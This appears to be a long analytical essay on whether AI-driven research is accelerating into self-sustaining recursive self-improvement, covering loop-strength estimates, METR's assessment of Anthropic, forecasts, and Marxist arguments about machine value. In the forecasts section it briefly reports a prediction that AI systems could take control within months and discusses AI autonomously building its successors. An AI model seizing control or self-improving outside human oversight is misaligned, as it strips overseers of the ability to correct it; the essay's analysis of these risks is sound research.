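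Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have been at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

To see how close the company might be, Cunningham and colleagues look at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's researchers later estimated that AI had quadrupled their output. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gives

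ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 per cent per point. The strength of the loop is then

1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

which is below one. If staff and chips stopped growing, progress would slow down. For the loop to have reached one over the same 16 points, researchers would have needed to become nearly twelve times as productive.

### How easily the answer changes

In a July note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's authors, described the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The table changes one input at a time.

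| Change | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 0.21 |
| Research effort grows ninefold a year instead of threefold | 0.28 |
| AI has doubled researchers' output, not quadrupled it | 0.28 |
| Researchers' labour makes up only a third of research effort | 0.19 |

The growth of efficiency matters most, because it alone can change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate of threefold growth a year, which covers only the main phase of training. They also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth for the whole process of making a model. The lowest estimate, 1.5-fold growth, comes from Gundlach and colleagues' work on small models and would be more relevant if efficiency gains depend on ever larger training runs.

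Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. The use of coding models inside OpenAI has grown very rapidly, and if that counts as research effort, the same progress took more effort, so the return on effort was lower. They leave this use out because they don't know what share of research spending it represents.

The fourfold gain is the least reliable number. It comes from a survey of people using Mythos Preview, while the 16 points measure the lead of Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they note that a gain in people's own work overstates the gain in research. The last line of the table corrects for this with an older estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

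The estimate could instead be too low, because an average over 16 points hides any recent rise. If the first eight points had made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the next eight had produced the rest of the gain, the gain over the later eight would have been about 12 per cent per point, and the loop's strength would now be 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

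### Naam's lower estimate

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His estimate corresponds to a present strength between 0.1 and 0.2 on the scale used here.

His range can be reproduced with another method that Cunningham and colleagues suggest, which uses spending in place of surveys. A company can get more AI labour by running more copies of a model or by using a more capable one. From work published in 2023, they infer that one more ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more copies. To find the effect on research as a whole, one multiplies this by the share of R&D spending that goes on running AI researchers. No AI company publishes that share. If it were 10 per cent, the strength of the loop would be

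1 × (0.10 × 0.15) × 6.5 ≈ 0.10

at the low end and, with 0.30 in place of 0.15, about 0.20 at the high end. Naam may have reached his figure by another route, but these assumptions give exactly his range.

The two estimates differ mainly in how much research they credit to AI. The survey method relies on researchers' reports that they produce four times as much with AI, and treats the whole research effort as having quadrupled. The spending method counts AI labour only in proportion to what the company pays for it. If AI labour accounts for 10 per cent of spending, doubling the number of AI researchers would raise research effort by only about 7 per cent.

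That estimate is probably too low for a company that is changing rapidly. The method assumes that managers have already balanced their budget, so that an extra dollar would be equally useful spent on people, experiments or AI labour. When the use of coding models grows 100-fold in six months, managers evidently have not reached that balance yet.

Naam also cites more direct evidence, figures OpenAI published on how often its agents complete real research tasks without human help. The agents succeeded 86 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. July's results were similar to those for January to July as a whole.

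On benchmarks, models appear able to complete much longer tasks. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five more ECI points roughly double the length of task a model can complete. Naam applies this rule to METR's tests and gets about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol at the same 80 per cent success rate, 16 times OpenAI's figure. He concedes that the tasks differ. A failure in OpenAI's data may also mean only that a researcher stepped in to save time. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to infer the loop's strength from benchmarks.

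### Estimates that favour acceleration

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a more favourable result in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked whether progress would speed up further once AI had taken over the research, which depends on whether the return to research exceeds one. To estimate that return, they compared the rate of progress in several areas of software with the growth in the number of human researchers working on them, and concluded that the software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown.

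Cunningham and colleagues put the same number at exactly one. Much of the difference could come from how one measures effort. Suppose that in one year the number of researchers in a field grows by half, their stock of chips triples, and efficiency triples. Counting only people gives a return of ln 3 / ln 1.5, or 2.7, because this attributes the extra chips' contribution to the researchers. If compute is a large part of effort, the true return is much closer to one. Whether full automation would lead to an explosion on a fixed stock of chips therefore depends heavily on how severe the compute bottleneck is.

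The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas measured effort in money and found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each further unit of it has cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely but does not rule one out. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November post on Noahpinion, summarises their argument.

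All these estimates leave out the money that better AI brings in. In April 2026, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek published a general theory that includes it. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* illustrates similar loops with an example in which AI can do 20 per cent of the tasks in every sector, including research. The AI workers raise output both directly and through research, and the economy can reinvest the extra output in more compute. The column argues that an intelligence explosion "has become a question of parameters".

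Cunningham and colleagues adapt the theory to their own model but do not put numbers into it. The figures above allow a rough calculation. If labour makes up a third of research effort and compute the rest, the research loop has a strength of 0.19. For the combined strength of all the loops to reach one, each ECI point would have to raise the compute budget by about 7.5 per cent, which would more than triple the budget over 16 points.

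This is plausible for a single AI company, since revenue at the leading laboratories has roughly tripled each year, although not all of that growth comes from better models. But the whole economy is still very far from it. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

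The money loop is also the one Roberts's objection threatens, because investors who expect later profits now pay for much of the laboratories' compute.

### Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled

The best outside evidence of an actual acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data, including results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

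The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

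Estimates of the speed-up have risen over the autumn. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September system card for Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more. A later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

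Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choices made in the analysis, and was 1.4 when other developers' models were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

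Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say how much AI was speeding up the research.

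Other critics attribute the growth in capability to spending on compute. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only a faster increase in training compute. Anthropic could have spent the money on experiments and on running AI systems that do research, in which case some of the added compute would itself be help from AI.

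### What a doubling implies about the loop

A loop can double the speed of progress without being able to sustain itself. Suppose growth in staff and chips would by itself add 10 ECI points a year, and the loop has a strength of 0.5. The 10 points improve research enough to add another 5, those add 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20 points a year. Progress doesn't keep speeding up, though, and it would slow if staff and chips stopped growing.

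In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop of constant strength s eventually makes progress 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Their estimate of 0.56 for s gives a factor of 2.3, close to what METR found two months later. Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 gives a factor of only 1.1 to 1.25. If METR is right that the pace of progress has doubled and that AI caused four fifths of the increase, s is about 0.44 and Naam's estimate is too low. His range fits only if the true acceleration is near the bottom of the range METR considers plausible.

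The formula assumes that the loop has already run many times, but the acceleration began only in late 2025 and each new generation of models takes months. If only the first round had taken effect, the 10 points would have led to just one further addition, which would also have to be 10 points to produce a doubling. The loop's strength would then be one, the threshold at which it sustains itself. METR's result is therefore compatible with a loop that will settle at double speed and with one that is about to sustain itself.

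Staff estimates suggest a stronger loop. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. This doubling exceeds the 15 per cent threshold if the newer model scores less than about 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5. But Infobae notes that METR considers such polls very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers.

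Shortly before METR's report, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to *Iron Makes Iron*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

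### Dated forecasts

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. The table gives the event in each case.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in a METR pilot study, August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 20% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the same study | The same | 8% (median) |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | By the end of 2028, an AI system exists that could build its own successor autonomously | 60% |
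| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 | Likely |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 | 35–65% |

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of prediction. Cunningham and colleagues report the superforecasters' forecasts along with Clark's. The question in the pilot study was about speed, so the threefold acceleration could happen while people still ran the research. Clark's forecast is about ability, so it would come true even if a laboratory had such a system but chose not to let it build anything.

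METR's findings make the superforecasters' 8 per cent look low. The ECI rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so the fact that Anthropic's scores are growing twice as fast as before implies that its effective compute is too, or about that. The superforecasters were asked about a factor of three, which METR would not have been surprised to see more than two years early. However, one company's progress on its own index would not settle the forecast for the whole field.

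The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that one member, Eli Lifland, now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 instead of around 2030. The forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Thezvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months, a forecast about power as well as research.

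METR's report was the largest single influence on the group's new dates, so they do not independently confirm METR's result. If the acceleration turned out to be 1.3-fold, or mostly an effect of the index, much of the case for 2027 would be lost. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this and changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment, according to Infobae.

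Dwarkesh Patel expects rapid progress for a different reason. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports his argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where systems that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 have since solved some of the hardest open problems. He says that in both fields computers can check answers and give a system thousands of rounds of practice. He calculates that an automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work in a week. The comparison with mathematics is good for making training code run faster, but much weaker for deciding which experiments deserve a large training run.

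OpenAI aims to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and alignment, and said it was "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express. This is a target rather than a forecast, and the company gives no probability of meeting it. It also has commercial reasons to sound confident.

### Measurements that would change the estimates

The most useful figure an AI company could publish is the share of its R&D spending that goes on running AI researchers. If one ECI point is worth 30 per cent more copies of a model, the loop reaches the threshold, by the spending method, when that share is about 51 per cent. If a point is worth only 15 per cent more copies, the loop falls just short even when the whole budget goes on AI labour. Outsiders would also need a newer estimate of this value, because the current one combines two studies that used different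 tasks and different generations of models.

A controlled trial could measure the effect of capability on research directly. A company would randomly give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same number of people and the same compute for experiments. If the models were five ECI points apart, the teams with the newer model would get about 1.5 times as much research done at the calibration's 9 per cent per point, and 2.2 times as much at the 15 per cent threshold. That difference is large enough for a fairly small trial to detect, provided that somebody can score the research.

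Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the training compute of models released since 2024. This data would help determine whether efficiency is growing threefold or tenfold a year, a difference that can by itself move their estimate across the threshold. Measuring efficiency at several model sizes would show how much of that growth would continue if training runs stopped getting bigger. They think companies could feasibly publish the data on their list, but the redactions in METR's report suggest that companies will be reluctant to release the figures outsiders most need.

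## The argument that machines take their value from human labour

Investors pay for the chips, electricity and salaries that recursive self-improvement needs because they expect a return. According to the objection from labour value, machines that designed and built themselves would eventually earn them no return. The objection rests on Karl Marx's 1867 account of machinery.

### What a machine passes on

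In *Capital Volume One*, Marx uses cotton spinning to explain where a product's value comes from. Yarn takes part of its value from the cotton and the small portion of the spindle that wears away, and the spinner's work adds the rest as new value. Marx argues that the same hour of spinning both adds new value and transfers the old. It adds an hour of new value because it is an hour of human effort, which he calls abstract labour. It transfers the existing value to the yarn because it is the specific work of turning cotton into yarn, which he calls concrete labour.

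To separate the two effects, he imagines an invention that lets a spinner spin 36 pounds of cotton in 6 hours instead of 36 hours. Six hours of work still add the same amount of new value, but that value is spread across six times as much yarn, so each pound receives a sixth of the new value it did before. The value the spinner transfers from the cotton to the yarn, however, is six times as great, because he uses six times as much cotton.

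A machine creates no new value. Its value comes from the labour that went into making it, and passes to its products as it wears out. If a machine is worth £1,000 and lasts 1,000 days, then £1 of its value goes into each day's output, although the whole machine runs every day. A machine that took 500 days of labour to make can never add more than 500 days of labour to its products, however useful it is. Wind, water and the timber of virgin forests also help to make useful things, but they add no value because nobody made them. A machine built by other machines, from ore that machines had mined, would add no value for the same reason.

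Marx counts the labour of repairing a machine along with the labour of building it. He also measures a machine's value by the labour needed to make it now, whatever it took originally. If someone finds a way to make the same machine with half the labour, every existing one loses half its value and from then on passes on half as much to its products.

This raises the question of why factory owners buy machines at all. Suppose people work 12 hours a day and produce the equivalent of their wages in six. The other six hours are surplus, which goes to the owner. If machinery makes food and clothing so cheap that four hours cover the wages, the surplus grows to eight hours without anybody working longer. Marx calls this gain relative surplus value. An article from Oxford University Press (2017) explains that because machines bring in extra surplus value, capitalists infer that machines are a source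 of value, which Marx denies. In his account, the machine has only increased the owner's share of what the workers produce.

Marx wrote in *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63* that the general purpose of machinery is to lessen the value of a commodity, and therefore its price. *Capital* gives the same purpose and adds a second, which is to lengthen the part of the working day in which workers produce surplus value. Falling value is therefore no objection to ordinary machines, and anyone who thinks it would defeat the purpose of self-designing ones has to explain why they are different.

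### A worked example

A machine takes 1,000 hours of human labour to build and 200 to maintain, and it makes 10,000 units before it wears out. It passes on

(1,000 + 200) / 10,000 = 0.12 hours

to each unit, or about seven minutes. If each generation of machines needs a tenth of the human labour of the last, the next one passes on 0.012 hours (43 seconds) and the one after that 0.0012 hours (about 4 seconds). The figure never quite reaches zero, but it gets as close as one likes.

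This leaves out the wear on the machine that does the building. If the first machine spends a tenth of its working life making its successor, it passes on a tenth of its 1,200 hours. The successor then contains 120 hours of new human labour and 120 hours from the first machine, and it passes on 0.024 hours per unit, twice the figure without wear. The third machine contains 12 new hours and 24 from the second, and passes on 0.0036 hours per unit. Value falls more slowly when wear is counted, but it still approaches zero.

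Marx's rule about present conditions makes the value fall even faster. Suppose the first machine is halfway through its life, with 600 hours of value left, when it becomes possible to make an equally good one with a tenth of the labour. Its remaining value drops to 60 hours, and its owner loses the other 540.

The labour a machine passes on to each product can also become negligible without any saving in the labour needed to build it, if the machine produces enough. A machine that still took 1,200 hours to build but made a million units would pass on 0.0012 hours to each, the same as the third-generation machine. Marx makes this point in the chapter on machinery, which Bibliomania reproduces, using figures from a lecture by a Mr Baynes of Blackburn. One horse-power could drive 450 spindles of one type or 15 power looms, so its daily cost was spread over the output of either 450 spindles or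 15 looms. A sufficiently productive machine therefore passes on very little labour to each product, even if machines don't build themselves.

### The Fragment on Machines

Nine years before *Capital* came out, Marx had considered a much more automated economy in a passage of the *Grundrisse*, notebooks he did not publish. Later readers named the passage *The Fragment on Machines*. He describes factories in which workers no longer use the tools but watch over and regulate a process that runs mostly by itself. Output depends less on hours worked than on the state of science and technology, and invention becomes a business. He calls the social knowledge embodied in the machinery the "general intellect", using the English phrase. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* connects the phrase with the March of Intellect, the British enthusiasm for mass education in the 1820s.

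Marx writes that once direct labour is no longer the main source of wealth, "labour time ceases and must cease to be its measure", and production based on exchange value breaks down. Capital itself causes this, because it keeps reducing the labour that production needs while treating labour time as the only measure and source of wealth.

At this point the passage is about wealth, meaning useful things, and it is hard to deny that hours of work become a poor guide to the quantity of useful things in an automated economy. This is a narrower claim than the prediction some readers find here, that automation will eventually stop labour from creating value. A few pages earlier, Marx calls it absurd to treat machinery as a source of value independent of labour time. He says machinery raises the value of a product only because it is itself a product of labour, or because it increases the surplus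 part of the working day. *Capital* makes both points too, so the two texts give the same account of what a machine contributes.

The *Fragment* and *Capital* are harder to reconcile on the breakdown. Heinrich (2013), in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, considers the passage a misconception that Marx overcame in *Capital*. He argues that Marx had not yet developed the concept of relative surplus value or the distinction between abstract and concrete labour, and that Marx's ideas about crises also changed after 1857. This criticism is serious because, with the concepts of *Capital*, a fall in the labour needed for each product is the normal way for profits to grow. If a shirt that used to take ten hours now takes one, labour time still measures its value, which is now one hour. But the *Fragment* already outlines the idea of relative surplus value, since it says that machinery lets workers produce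 their own keep in less time.

In *Marx against Marx*, Spence objects instead that the *Fragment* is mainly about fixed capital, which means machinery and other lasting equipment, and that this emphasis gives it too narrow a view of labour and value. If he is right, admirers of the "general intellect" have taken a risk by drawing a theory of the knowledge economy from these pages.

The *Fragment* gives less support to the objection than its dramatic language suggests. Marx expects a system of ownership and exchange to break down, but he says explicitly that machinery does not lose its use-value when it ceases to be capital. He expects productive power to grow very rapidly once the workers themselves control the surplus. The passage would count against recursive self-improvement only if nobody would build better machines except for profit, which Marx did not believe.

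### Four premises

Applied to machines that design their successors, the argument runs:

1. A machine's value is the human labour needed to build and maintain it.
2. Self-designing machines remove that labour.
3. So their value falls towards zero.
4. So the process undermines its own economic point.

The fall in value follows from the first two premises as long as "that labour" means the same thing in both. In the first premise, it includes everything from mining the ore to replacing a broken part. Self-design removes only the design labour. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 building hours in the example are spent on design, and the other 600 hours, for construction and maintenance, stay the same. The table shows the hours each machine passes on to a unit, excluding wear on its parent.

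| Generation | All human labour falls tenfold each time | Only design labour falls tenfold each time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Second | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| Third | 0.0012 | 0.0606 |
| Eventual limit | 0 | 0.06 |

If only design becomes automatic, the machine loses half its value and keeps the rest. The argument therefore works only if machines also build and maintain themselves.

The last step is harder to justify, because the premises before it are about "value" in the sense of labour time, not about prices, profits or anyone's reasons for building a machine. The economic point of a machine could be its usefulness, and the third machine in the example makes as many units as the first. If the point is the money its owner gets for the units, defenders of the argument have to show that prices follow labour time. If the point is profit, they have to show that profit depends on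 human labour, and say whether that labour must be in the same firm or can be anywhere in the economy. The objection seems stronger than it is if the meaning of "value" changes from labour time to one of these other things without acknowledgement.

Marx accused his opponents of a similar confusion. The economist Wilhelm Roscher had approved of the remark that an oil mill produces a new value, different from the labour of building the mill. Marx replied that by "value" Roscher meant oil. Someone who concludes that a machine is not worth having because no labour went into it makes the reverse mistake, treating a lack of value in Marx's sense as a lack of usefulness.

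### Caffentzis on machines and value

The best-known modern defence of Marx's position is "Why Machines Cannot Create Value", a 1990s essay by the American philosopher George Caffentzis. A Spanish translation appears in his collection *En letras de sangre y fuego* (Caffentzis 2020). The essay begins with forecasts from the early 1960s that his generation would have so much leisure that filling it would be a problem. Caffentzis reports that total hours of waged work in the United States instead rose by 57 per cent between 1970 and 1993, while robots and computers spread through industry. He blames the failed forecasts partly on the belief that machines create value. The blogger Sandwichman (2016) quotes this opening to counter a more recent prediction of an automated, post-work society.

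The employment figures show that three decades of new technology had not made workers unnecessary. But firms might have hired more people even if machines did create value, so the figures don't show where value comes from.

Caffentzis's main argument concerns an imaginary machine that runs for ever without fuel. The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz said people had tried so hard to build one because it would do endless work for nothing and, since work is money, make money out of nothing. Caffentzis answers, on Marx's behalf, that the machine would create no value. It would cost nothing, so it would have no value to pass on, and its owner could profit only because it made goods cheaper to produce. He compares the machine's inventors with the alchemists, who hoped to get rich by making gold but would have ruined its price if they had succeeded.

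The comparison with gold shows that a good doesn't keep a high price once it is plentiful. But the larger supply alone would make gold cheap, and economists who reject the labour theory expect that too. The comparison therefore doesn't particularly support the claim that value comes from labour.

Caffentzis also asks whether computers change anything. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one very simple type of machine could carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. Caffentzis concludes that machines could in principle do any mental or manual task that people can standardise and repeat. He therefore argues that labour is special because workers can refuse to work, rather than because of their skill. His conclusion about standardised tasks makes the objection's second premise more plausible, since he doesn't claim that research or design is beyond machines.

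He also acknowledges that Marx had a political reason for taking this position. Marx could have argued that machines do create value and that it belongs to everyone, since society as a whole produced the science behind them. But in the 1860s he was trying to persuade trade unionists that strikes could succeed. Mill owners had boasted of the "Iron Man", an automatic spinning machine that an engineer had built at the request of employers whose workers were on strike. A theory in which only labour creates value implied that the owners could never do without their workers. The theory's usefulness to Marx is not evidence that it is true.

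### Machines that reproduce

Caffentzis had considered machines that make themselves several years earlier. Caffentzis, in *On Africa and Self-Reproducing Automata*, a set of notes from 1986 that he expanded in 1989, starts from von Neumann's design. He imagines a machine that, after the first unit, makes itself out of raw materials and does all its own repairs without human labour. If the first unit costs C and has n descendants, each one's share of the original cost is

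C / n

which approaches zero as n grows. If the first machine took a million hours of labour, a thousand descendants would have a thousand hours each, and a million descendants would have an hour each.

Under Marx's rule about present conditions, value would disappear even faster than this. Once one self-reproducing machine exists, making another takes no labour, so the value of every such machine should drop to zero at once. The C/n formula describes how an owner might spread the original cost over the machines, which is an accounting question.

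Because these machines involve no labour, they also produce no surplus value. Caffentzis nevertheless thinks their owners could make large profits through transfers of value from industries that employ many people. So he accepts premises much like the first three, with self-reproduction in place of self-design, but rejects the conclusion that an industry without labour would be unprofitable. His warning is about capitalism as a whole. The investment would be enormous and risky, and he expects it to lead to lower wages and longer hours for workers in the poorest countries, especially in Africa.

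Michael Roberts comes closest to the full argument, since he expects vanishing profits to end investment, but his argument doesn't require robots to design better successors. The essay in *Cosmonaut* is about machines in general, in a sense broad enough to include a horse pulling a cart. None of these authors states all four premises about self-improving machines, so the argument in that form is a reconstruction.

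Roberts and Caffentzis argue differently, so an error in Roberts's account of investment would leave Caffentzis's thesis intact. Caffentzis also expects the owners of self-reproducing machines to make profits, which counts against Roberts's conclusion.

### The human labour behind AI systems

The second premise is partly a factual claim, and in late 2026 it is far from true. So far, AI systems have mostly taken over work that research staff used to do. According to an older estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing a model. If AI did all of the researchers' work, the other two thirds of the cost, mostly for compute, would remain.

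Much of that money pays for labour at other companies. Technicians keep the machines in chip factories running, and other workers make those machines, refine the silicon and mine the metals. Builders and electricians put up the data centres and connect them to the grid, and people still do most of the physical repairs.

Caffentzis noticed the same dependence in the 1980s. He wrote that automation still relied on the skilled workers and factory staff who designed and built the automatic machines, and he cited strikes by women in Filipino chip factories as an example of the power this reliance gave such workers.

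Producing training data also takes human labour. People label images, compare a model's answers and say which is better, and write out good solutions for a model to imitate. Specialists such as doctors and programmers do some of this work. Their recorded judgements become material for a system that may later do the judging. The *Fragment* describes a close parallel from an earlier period, in which the division of labour gradually makes workers' movements more mechanical until a mechanism can take their place. *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2026) places AI in this history, starting from Marx's chapters on the organisation of labour and machinery. Models already grade some of each other's work, so the labour of producing data is easier to automate than physical repairs.

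AI companies don't publish the hours of labour behind a model, and shares of cost are a poor substitute. Spending on chips exaggerates the labour in them, because part of a chip's price is profit. Differences in pay distort the figures in the other direction. A million dollars could employ one very well-paid researcher for a year, or 50 full-time annotators at $10 an hour. Marx counts an hour of skilled labour as several hours of simple labour, so the researcher's year would be worth more than one annotator's, but he leaves the exact ratio to a social process that producers aren't aware of. Using pay to set the ratio would mean calculating labour values from prices, which the theory is supposed to explain by labour values.

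A rough calculation in wages can still show how much human labour self-design might remove. Suppose a model costs $100 million, $33 million goes to researchers, and half of the remaining $67 million ends up as wages somewhere in the supply chain. Total wages are then about $67 million, and automating all the research would remove half of them. If only a fifth of the remaining $67 million ended up as wages, automating the research would remove about 71 per cent. The half and the fifth are invented figures, but any plausible share would leave substantial labour in place. Removing the rest would require great progress in robotics. Recursive self-improvement might speed up that progress by producing better robot designers, though people would still have to build the first robots.

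The objection's result also depends on whether the product is a copy of a finished model, the model itself or an answer it produces. Copying a file takes almost no work, so under Marx's rule one more copy of the weights already has a labour value close to zero, even without self-improvement. If the product is a model of that quality, which a competitor without the weights would have to develop from scratch, its labour value includes the work of thousands of people. Most leading companies keep their best models' weights private and sell answers, each of which uses a little electricity and a little of a chip's life.

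The labour behind each new model has probably been growing, since the leading companies' staff and the world's stock of AI chips have each roughly tripled every year. In the worked example, this is like a second machine that takes 3,600 hours to build instead of 1,200. If it also makes 300,000 units instead of 10,000, it passes on 0.012 hours of labour to each, the same as if its labour had fallen to a tenth and its output had stayed at 10,000. The products get cheaper just as fast in both cases, but here the industry employs three times as many people, who on Marx's own account are still creating value.

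## Whether only human labour can create value

The engineers, electricians and annotators behind an AI system all use machines, but in Marx's theory only the people create new value. If the objection's first premise is more than a definition, an hour of human work must differ in some relevant way from an hour of work by a horse, an engine or an AI system. Some Marxists say the difference lies in what people can do, and others say it lies in the terms on which employers hire them.

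### A taxi driver in a box

In his *Cosmonaut* essay on machines, Ian Wright defends Marx's conclusion but thinks most of the usual arguments for it fail. He tests them with a thought experiment. A taxi company puts its driver in a box, so that customers can give directions and pay but can't see who is driving. The company then replaces the driver with a robot that drives in the same way and costs as much to make and maintain as the driver earned. Income and costs stay the same, so profit does too, and the robot seems to produce a surplus just as the driver did.

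One common reply is that every industry employs people, while any particular machine is useful in only a few. Wright answers that every industry also uses machines of some kind. Caffentzis argues that workers differ from machines because they can refuse to work. Wright points out that profit also stops when machines break down. Strikes explain why value sometimes isn't created, but they don't show that people alone create it when they are working.

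Wright also rejects the reply that value is a social relation measured in labour time, because this only restates the claim. *Humans, Robots and Values* (Renaud and Cockshott, 2016) shows that one could measure an economy's costs in oil instead. It defines a product's oil value as the number of barrels needed, directly or indirectly, to make it. In a working economy, producing a barrel of oil takes less than a barrel. If it takes a third of a barrel, each barrel produced yields a surplus of two thirds of a barrel. The same is true of steel and electricity, so labour is not the only input that yields more than it takes to replace.

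Gil Schaeffer makes a related complaint in a letter to the magazine, *Comment on "Why Machines Don't Create Value"* (2021), accusing Marx of keeping "two sets of accounting books". If a machine takes 500 days of labour to make and helps to produce 500,000 goods, Marx counts it as adding 1.44 minutes of labour to each. If the goods a worker lives on also took 500 days of labour to produce, the same method would count the worker as adding 1.44 minutes, but Marx counts all the hours the worker puts in. Schaeffer argues that no capitalist would buy a machine that didn't add more than it cost. A defender of Marx therefore needs to identify a difference between people and machines that doesn't come from the accounting.

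### What people can do and machines can't

Wright answers that the taxi test is too short. It compares profits at one moment, but he reads Marx's theory as an explanation of why profits change. Suppose Uber switches to robots while Lyft keeps its human drivers, and customers then start wanting restaurant meals delivered. The robots continue to carry only passengers, but the human drivers begin to deliver meals between rides, and Lyft's profits rise. Wright concludes that humans have "universal causal powers" and machines only "particular" ones. He means that a machine could take over any single job, but only people can find ways to work harder or smarter in every job.

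This difference is real, but it isn't enough to support the objection. If both companies start out making £50 a day per taxi and deliveries add £10, Lyft makes £60, while Uber's driverless taxis still make £50. Wright's thesis explains the extra £10, but not the £50 that the robots continue to earn. He thinks machines can maintain existing profits only "for a time", because competitors will innovate. In an economy with no human innovators left, that competitive pressure would disappear, and profits might stagnate without falling to zero.

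Profits can also rise when no worker has thought of anything new. Ross (2023) notes in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that output can grow because firms use existing machines more or exploit nature more heavily. He also doubts that the thesis is Marx's, since Marx ridiculed the idea that labour has a "supernatural creative power". Schaeffer adds that Marx assumed capitalists, rather than workers, introduce new techniques. The thesis could still be true even if it is Wright's own and not Marx's.

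Wright had suggested a mechanism for it in 2005, in the mailing-list exchange with Cockshott. He compared the flow of money to the signal in a thermostat. If people want more bread, its price rises and more workers take up baking. Money measures human labour, he argued, because only people respond to the signal by changing the kind of work they do. Robots would not do so, "at least for the foreseeable future". Renaud and Cockshott point out that trading programs already enter into contracts they have calculated will be profitable, so machines can respond to prices. But trading programs don't respond by switching to a different kind of work, which is the flexibility Wright had in mind.

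### An AI system that redesigns its own production

According to Wright's essay, machines lack the general ability to notice ways of getting more output from fewer inputs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve did something similar when it sped up part of Gemini's training. Wright could fairly call this a particular power, because people chose the routine and wrote the test for success. But if an AI system examined its whole production process, found the step that used the most resources, invented a better one and used it to train its successor, it would be working smarter in exactly Wright's sense.

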